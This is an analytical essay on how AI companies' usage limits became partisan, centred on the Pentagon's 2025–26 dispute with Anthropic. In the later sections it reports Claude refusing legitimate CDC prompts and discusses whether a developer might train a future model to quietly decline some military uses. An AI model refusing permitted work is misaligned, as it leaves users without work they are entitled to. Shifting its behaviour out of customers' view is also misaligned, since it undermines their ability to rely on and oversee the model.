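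In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had gone back on its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies would use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own.

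Williams and Freund still came to view the new policy fairly favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But it still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. It can also still rewrite the policy, and it lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026.

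Anthropic published the February version on the same day that Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. The threat probably didn't cause the change, because the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year. Also, the Pentagon dispute was over what customers could do with Claude, and no party leader had attacked the promise to pause. Politics still mattered indirectly, since Anthropic might have kept the promise if it had expected regulation to bind its rivals too.

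### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit

Public pressure can also make a company enforce a limit more strictly. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli-based publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May it had announced that a review found no evidence of the Israeli military breaking its terms, but acknowledged that it could not see everything customers did.

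After The Guardian's report, Microsoft commissioned another review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence to support parts of the story. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Employees had been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military for more than a year, and some had occupied Smith's office in August. Microsoft did not openly give in to the protesters and dismissed several of them, but they had helped keep the subject in the news. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without looking at its customer's data.

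Microsoft's rule was partly contractual and partly technical. The company relied on its customer's promise to comply and on journalists to discover a breach, but it ran the servers, so it could switch the services off once it knew. Meta cannot cut off someone who has downloaded Llama. But as with Maven, a company's withdrawal did not necessarily end the activity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

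Enforcing the rule was probably in Microsoft's commercial interest. The unit accounted for a tiny part of Microsoft's sales, while the story threatened the company's reputation with other customers and its own staff. Israel's government also had far less power over Microsoft than the US government has over an American AI company. Microsoft could enforce its rule without risking its largest market, and it continued to provide other services to the Israeli military.

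### What competition and money can do without a party label

Under President Biden, a Democrat, Google returned to large Pentagon contracts, and OpenAI and Meta then opened their products to the military. Trump's later attacks on Anthropic therefore cannot explain why AI companies began to loosen their military restrictions. The companies wanted defence revenue, and the war in Ukraine and competition with China had made defence work more respectable in the technology industry. These pressures would probably have continued under a different president.

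Palantir had taken over Google's work on Maven by the end of 2019, but Google kept its weapons pledge until 2025, so a willing competitor was not enough by itself to end the pledge. By 2025, staying out of military work meant giving up a share of programmes worth billions of dollars, where it had once meant giving up one small contract. The employees who had demanded the pledge had also lost influence. A restriction seems to become vulnerable when it blocks a lot of business and few people with power over the company still want it.

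OpenAI and Anthropic kept narrower restrictions when they began selling to the military. OpenAI still forbade the use of its models to develop weapons, and Anthropic still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions blocked far fewer sales than a ban on all military customers would have. Google, by contrast, deleted its weapons exclusion altogether, and a handful of companies is too small a sample to establish a rule. But if companies usually keep such narrow restrictions under commercial pressure, something else must help explain why they would remove them at a government's insistence. That could be procurement pressure as easily as a party label.

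Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that political attacks make companies give way. It dropped a promise that no party had attacked but kept two restrictions that Hegseth was threatening to override. A long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading AI developers, whereas its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, though the government's penalties soon put much more at risk.

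## How limits on AI came to be labelled partisan, 2023 to January 2026

The first partisan dispute over AI was about what chatbots wrote, not companies' rules on weapons or surveillance. In early 2023 conservatives shared examples of ChatGPT agreeing to write a poem praising Joe Biden but declining to write one about Donald Trump. According to PBS, Elon Musk promoted Grok, the chatbot his company xAI launched that November, as an alternative to "woke AI". ("Woke" is a mostly hostile word for left-wing ideas about race and gender.) By January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was using similar language about suppliers' usage restrictions and had made removing them Pentagon policy.

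### Biased chatbots and Biden's order

Critics of biased chatbots got their best-known example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator drew America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where this made no sense. The critics were right that a developer's choices about diversity had made its product less accurate. Google's pledge not to build weapons was still in force, but it played little part in the controversy.

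Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave Republicans a government policy to oppose. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and it directed federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI. At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) promised in its July platform to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The platform's short passage on AI does not mention companies' own usage restrictions.

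In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Biden's 110-page order, issued without Congress, "quickly politicized this issue" and ended growing support in both parties for legislation. If Thierer is right, the partisan label came from who made the rules as much as from their content. A company that writes its own rules for a government customer is open to a similar objection.

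Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with complaints about Biden's policies, including "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a name for efforts to help under-represented groups. Three days later Trump signed a replacement (Federal Register, 2025) that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, which included both safety reporting and protections against discrimination.

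### The "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke" AI at an event that the All-In podcast helped host, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). One of the podcast's presenters was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said (Michigan Public, 2025).

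*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) is milder than the speech. It requires any large language model that an agency buys to meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the second principle by disclosing such judgments, for example by sharing its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

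The order does not address usage restrictions. A supplier could forbid every military use of a model that satisfies both principles, or place no restrictions on a heavily slanted one. A buyer can test for slant by asking a model matched questions about politicians from each party, but has to read the contract to find limits on use.

Some free-market critics of Biden's policy also disliked this one. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, called ideological neutrality in AI "really just unworkable" and predicted that companies would change their models' speech to suit whoever was in power, according to The American Bazaar.

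*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of December 11, 2025 by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to carry out the order. It requires them to ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, which Vought describes as a document that separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of a product. He lists the policy beside user guides and technical summaries, and does not treat it as a sign of bias. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was still describing the government's policy as one of truth-seeking and neutrality.

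Vought gave agencies one way to connect political slant with safety limits, by letting those that want more information ask what kinds of output a supplier's safety filters block. The question is reasonable because a filter could suppress one side of a political argument. But safety filters also block instructions for making weapons, and an official looking for bias could mistake that kind of limit for political slant.

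### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Three weeks before Trump signed the "woke AI" order, a Senate vote showed that the parties disagreed little about regulating AI. The White House wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and argued that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). House Republicans added the moratorium to the budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

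The margin overstates how much senators agreed. The moratorium's supporters had already lost by the time of the vote, and even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. But some Republicans did oppose the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the amendment, wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, and seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. In September Josh Hawley of Missouri joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing that developers put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation before releasing them, which is stricter than anything Biden had ordered.

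Druckman and colleagues found that party cues moved opinion only where the parties looked polarised, and the parties did not look polarised on state AI laws in mid-2025. This was of limited help to AI companies, because Blackburn and Hawley wanted legislators to set the limits. A senator can hold that view and still think that a contractor should not tell the FBI what to do.

### A surveillance rule becomes political

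By September 2025, officials were complaining about a usage restriction in partisan terms. Albergotti reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (2025) that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because its policy prohibited domestic surveillance. The policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. Two senior officials told him they worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, "based on politics", and using vague terms so that it could interpret them broadly.

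The charge of vagueness was the stronger of the two. Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context, whereas OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seemed to leave room for legal monitoring. A contractor could build a product on Claude and find out too late that a customer's ordinary work broke Anthropic's rules. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so the contractor could not easily switch.

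The officials gave Albergotti no example of Anthropic allowing a Democratic administration to do something it had refused the Trump administration, and one of them said the position had long been in effect. But surveillance by immigration officers was a very partisan subject in 2025, so a rule that drew little attention when Anthropic applied it under Biden could look like opposition to Trump, even if the company hadn't changed it.

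Albergotti compared the rule with the terms for ordinary office software. An agency that buys Excel can use it to track weapons or pencils without asking Microsoft. The comparison explains why officials found Anthropic's policy presumptuous, but it leaves out Anthropic's concern about reliability, since a spreadsheet does not decide whom to flag as suspicious.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating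 the dangers of AI to win rules that would hurt start-ups.

A few days later Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic for its principles. He said the company had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). When Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Sacks treated the endorsement as proof of the company's political allegiance. He then said the real issue was the company's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic-leaning states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

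Sacks had now stretched the term "woke AI" to cover state safety laws. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and does not regulate a model's politics. Sacks had a better case against laws in some other states. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and conservatives argued that it would push developers to adjust accurate results.

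Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei gave a longer answer on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which offers evidence on three points.

- **Start-ups.** SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.
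- **Bias.** The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than those of most other major providers.
- **Party.** Anthropic had hired Republicans and Democrats, and its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. It had opposed the moratorium, but so had 99 senators.

The exemption largely refutes the charge that SB 53 would burden start-ups. But other states could pass laws without such an exemption, so it doesn't resolve Sacks's broader worry about "50 different states running in 50 different directions" (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California*, 2025). By then, the Senate had rejected a push against state laws and Trump had renewed it.

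Amodei mentioned that Anthropic refused to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, and linked this to the views of Hawley and another Republican senator, Tom Cotton, on selling chips to China, but he did not mention the surveillance rule that had annoyed officials a month earlier. A developer's refusal to serve a customer can therefore appeal to Republicans when it fits their view of national security.

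### Hiring, lobbying and campaign money

Republican officials and other critics had some factual grounds for suspecting that Anthropic leaned left. Sacks pointed out that the company had hired officials who worked on Biden's AI policy, and MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, later repeated the charge. Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

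Anthropic's lobbying was less one-sided. It spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first, and hired Continental Strategy, a firm founded by an ambassador from Trump's first term. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025, and found little evidence that Anthropic alone was responsible for the states' interest in regulation.

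Much larger sums went into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that technology firms had put more than $100 million into new pro-industry super PACs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the best known, Leading the Future. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In November 2025 two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started a rival group, Public First, to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards.

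Both groups planned to help candidates from both parties. Their donors evidently expected to find supporters and opponents of regulation in each party, so AI safety had probably not yet become a Democratic cause.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026

The Pentagon combined the two complaints in its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. Most of it is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model won't reliably do what its users intend.

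The discussion of usage restrictions is in one paragraph on "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

1. DEI and "social ideology" have no place in the department, so it must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful.
2. The department "must also" use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
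3. "Therefore" officials have 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The word "also" makes the requirement about usage restrictions an addition to the one about ideology. Hegseth did not write that usage restrictions were a form of DEI. The benchmarks follow from the ideology requirement and the contract clause from the usage requirement, so he could have deleted everything about ideology and still required the clause. The links between the two requirements are the heading, which presents both ideology and usage restrictions as idealism, and the single "therefore" that introduces the benchmarks and the clause.

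The phrase "may limit" is broad enough to cover a restriction on something the military has no plans to do, as long as the restriction could one day get in the way. The word "lawful" leaves the law as the only limit a supplier can insist on. The Pentagon, rather than the supplier, could still set stricter limits and change them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth did not explicitly rescind the existing preference for human control over autonomous weapons, but warns that commanders might interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

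"Tuning" is the hardest word to define. Developers use much the same training methods to make a model politically even-handed, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If a model declines to help plan an air strike, officials could disagree about whether that is ideology or a safety feature meant for civilians. Mieke Eoyang, a Pentagon official under Biden, told Politico that public models might not suit the military because their guardrails discourage violence. A Democratic defence secretary might therefore also have wanted fewer refusals. An industry expert quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that the military needs accurate answers, but thought the objectivity rule "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". He asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions.

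### From "usage policy" to "ideological"

Hegseth presented the strategy at Musk's SpaceX on January 12. He promised an end to "equitable AI" and other "social justice infusions that constrain and confuse our employment of this technology", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. PBS reported that he also said the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" and would operate "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

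That last phrase nearly repeats the memorandum's, but with "ideological constraints" in place of "usage policy constraints". The memorandum had treated a supplier's rules and a model's politics as separate matters, whereas the speech called the rules ideological. This was more than a slip, because a Pentagon official used the same wording in a statement to Albergotti that week. Albergotti also reported, in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026), that a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking said his line about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" referred to Anthropic.

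The new wording gave Republicans who had never thought about AI contracts a cue about their party's position. It grouped a ban on autonomous weapons with Google's AI-generated images of multiracial Founding Fathers, six weeks before Trump himself called Anthropic "woke".

The partisan label probably did not create the demand, however. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions in autumn 2025, before Hegseth called such restrictions ideological. He also required the clause in every AI contract, including any with xAI, whose owner supported the administration's campaign against "woke AI". A buyer that wanted control over its own tools would have asked all its suppliers for the same terms. Partisanship is more likely to have affected how officials treated a supplier that refused.

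## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, autumn 2025 to March 2026

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude, for about six months before it objected to Anthropic's restrictions. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through Palantir since November 2024, and the Pentagon moved to Claude Gov in March 2025, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The usage policy for Claude Gov allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

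While that policy was in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. The Pentagon's AI office signed the agreement worth up to $200 million in July, and in August the GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to Congress, the courts and the executive branch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

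A security clearance is a judgment about whether a company can protect secrets, so these approvals don't prove that anyone senior had thought about the usage policy. Officials may also have put up with the restrictions because they wanted the product and had few alternatives. Until shortly before March 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Still, officials evidently didn't think the restrictions alone made Anthropic dangerous.

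### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon first asked for different terms in September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" for itself and its contractors and subcontractors. From December 4 until March 4, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and exchanged drafts of contract language with him. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

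Anthropic's reason for the weapons restriction was that Claude makes mistakes and sometimes behaves unpredictably, and a mistake in an autonomous weapon could kill American troops or civilians. Amodei told Michael that this judgment came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He called such uses "simply outside the bounds" of what current technology could do safely. By that reasoning, Anthropic could lift the restriction once its models were reliable enough.

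Anthropic made a similar argument about surveillance, warning that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended and so break privacy laws by accident. But it also argued that existing law was written without AI in mind. Suppose the government may lawfully obtain many scattered records about a person. Officials reading such records themselves could assemble a detailed picture of only a few people, but an AI model could do it for millions without any change in the law.

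The reliability argument rests on technical knowledge, which Anthropic had more of than the Pentagon. The argument that the law is outdated is a political judgment, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should fix outdated laws. Anthropic also said that removing the two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values" and its founding purpose. That may have been sincere, but it helped officials describe the restrictions as ideology.

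Both sides took the argument to the public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. In early February Michael complained to the press that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things".

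### The meeting of February 24

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he "would love to work with" the company. He did not say its models were unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

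If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

These threats are hard to reconcile, because one would have removed Anthropic from military systems as a danger and the other would have forced it to stay in them. They make more sense as two ways of pressing Anthropic to sign. The Pentagon could answer that a product can be both valuable and risky, and that a supplier can do more harm when the military relies on it more. But someone who really feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models would be unlikely to want to depend on new ones it had built under compulsion.

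Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that he could not "in good conscience" agree to the terms. He had also repeatedly offered in private to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The posts of February 27

Trump announced the break on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline. He wrote that the United States would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military "fights and wins wars", and that this decision belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appointed. He accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service "instead of our Constitution", and said the company's selfishness was putting American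 lives at risk.

Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, adding that the government would not do business with the company again. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it didn't help during the phase-out, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

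Hegseth posted on X about an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with the dangers of AI. He called the company's conduct "corporate virtue-signaling that places Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He wrote that its real aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said he would replace the company with "a better and more patriotic service".

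Hegseth also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. Taken literally, this meant that a company using a Claude chatbot for customer service could not make boots for the army. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer agreed that the declaration had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that he knew of no statute that authorised it. When the judge asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer said, "I don't know." The government still would not agree to a court order against enforcing the ban.

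### The designations and an unfinished deal

The government produced its formal reasons after the posts, as the table shows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth publicly orders the designation and calls the decision final |
| March 2 | Michael completes a four-page memorandum on the risk from Anthropic |
| March 3 | Two senior officials recommend designation, and Hegseth signs |
| March 4, morning | Michael emails Amodei about a possible contract |
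| March 4, evening | Hegseth's department sends Anthropic formal notice |
| March 5 or 6 (accounts differ) | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic later had to sue in two courts. One, passed in 2010, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, covers a similar risk but defines it somewhat differently. No American company had previously received a designation under the 2010 law, and Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under the 2018 law. The Pentagon also cancelled the July 2025 agreement.

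Michael, who had led the negotiations, gave the only detailed justification. He wrote that the dispute had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into "an unacceptable national security threat". He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for a role in approving operations, and rose further when it used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, during active military operations Anthropic's leadership questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly permitted. He concluded that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

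On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." He thanked Amodei for sending a draft quickly and said he hoped the new language would work, as he was running out of time. At 8:48 that evening the department sent Anthropic a designation letter, according to the complaint reproduced in *anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before.

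Michael may have hoped, on the most charitable reading, that a contract would settle the dispute and lead Hegseth to withdraw the designation, but signing one would not have made a hostile supplier trustworthy. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms. In the court's view, the government had been privately pursuing a deal while publicly punishing Anthropic. The email at least shows that the two sides could still negotiate after the president had called Anthropic radical left.

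Amodei saw the dispute in partisan terms too. In an internal memo of February 27, which The Information published on March 4, he told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. He also attacked OpenAI, which had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The leak cannot have caused the designation, which Hegseth had already signed, but it may have made a later settlement harder.

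### The Pentagon's case, and Anthropic's answers

The Pentagon's case is stronger than the posts suggest. It starts from the principle that voters choose a president, who directs the armed forces within limits that Congress and the courts enforce. If a supplier can forbid something the law allows, voters cannot reverse its decision at an election. The department said it would not let "ANY company" set the terms for its operational decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Michael later applied the same principle to judges. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reported his complaint that a ruling in Anthropic's favour was an attempt to upend the president's role as commander-in-chief.

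Anthropic accepted the principle but said the principle did not oblige a company to sell its product for every purpose. It said the Pentagon could choose another supplier and that Anthropic would help it switch. This argument is good when the customer can easily leave, but weaker when one company's model is the only one in the classified cloud and contractors have built it into their own products. Refusal then works rather like a veto until a replacement is ready. That dependence could justify moving quickly to other suppliers, and perhaps a rule against relying on only one, but it is a weaker reason to stop civilian agencies from using Claude.

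#### Could Anthropic make an operation fail?

Michael's most serious charge was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Government lawyers said in a filing that the company could do so to serve its own interests instead of the country's (Frenkel, 2026).

The evidence rules out interference by Anthropic with a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic cannot change a model or shut it down after delivering it, and the model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no contrary evidence, and its later arguments to the district court no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model.

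A change in the next version is harder to rule out. Testers give a new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers, but they cannot try every situation. The Pentagon also can't simply keep the old version. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington later said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

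Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract and then subverted the model. That answers a charge of treachery, but the Pentagon can have grounds for concern even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow its idea of good values. If it sincerely believes that some military use is wrong, it might train a future model to decline that use, and commanders might find out only when they urgently need the model.

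Every AI developer trains its models in ways that customers can't fully inspect, and the government conceded to the district court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on trust, and it cited three episodes to explain why it had lost that trust.

#### The CDC, the telephone call and the operation in Venezuela

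The government repeatedly cited the prompts Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But those refusals came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

The episode does support the more modest claim that a developer can't foresee every legitimate use and that its safeguards will sometimes block one. But the "all lawful uses" clause would not have solved that problem, because it permits a customer to use a model for some purpose but doesn't stop the model from refusing. To prevent refusals, the Pentagon would have needed different training or filters, and Claude Gov already had some of both.

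The "approval role" came from a meeting on December 4, 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denied ever seeking a role in operational decisions and said it had proposed contract language disclaiming such a role. The court treated the leaders' reported remark as an offer to waive the restrictions in particular cases.

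Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but for an officer with minutes to act, having to call a company in San Francisco could be worse than a flat prohibition. The military can at least plan around a prohibition. Here the Pentagon had identified a real defect in Anthropic's offer, which the parties could have fixed by defining emergency exceptions in advance or by dropping the offer.

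The last episode concerned the operation of January 3, 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". He also said that the contract plainly allowed this use, so his worry was that Anthropic might object to uses its written restrictions didn't cover.

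Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the February 27 posts, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the work or about the work's legality or morality. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation. A military customer might reasonably want an explanation when a supplier asks such questions during an operation, but the Pentagon had received one before it imposed the penalties.

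A contractual limit could still have disrupted an operation by causing delay. Contractors such as Palantir also agreed to the usage policy. If one of their lawyers had thought a planned use might break it, the contractor could have hesitated or asked Anthropic for an opinion. Amodei told Hegseth that he knew of no case of the restrictions obstructing a mission, and the government named none. Even so, the risk of delay is a better reason for the Pentagon to want clear terms than the risk of sabotage.

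### How far the party label mattered

The Trump administration had approved Claude three times in the summer of 2025 with the same restrictions in place, and it wanted "all lawful uses" from every supplier. Republican control and the demand itself are therefore weak evidence of a partisan motive. The Pentagon could press Anthropic harder as other AI systems became available for classified work.

The private negotiations were not noticeably partisan either. The district court called them "consistently respectful". In the passages the court quotes from his memorandum, Michael complains about control, reliability and hostile publicity, not the company's politics. In April three appeals judges described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for one of the designations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

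Trump's and Hegseth's posts are the best evidence that politics affected what came next. A buyer who objects only to two clauses doesn't need to call the seller radical left or promise a more patriotic replacement. Conceding on the clauses would have met the Pentagon's stated need but would not have answered an attack on Anthropic's ideology. Trump also said the government would never deal with the company again, which removed one ordinary reason for a supplier to concede, the prospect of future business.

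The breadth of the penalties also counts against a purely military explanation. Under Trump's order, agencies such as the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude even to design a website. The court observed that if the Pentagon feared for its operations, it "could just stop using Claude".

However, Hegseth had already threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies at the February 24 meeting, where, by the undisputed account, he called its concerns understandable. The breadth of the penalties was therefore at least partly a bargaining tactic he had chosen before the president called the company woke. Hostility to Anthropic's politics is also hard to separate from anger at its public defiance. The court found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in the press, and they might have wanted to punish a conservative company for the same thing.

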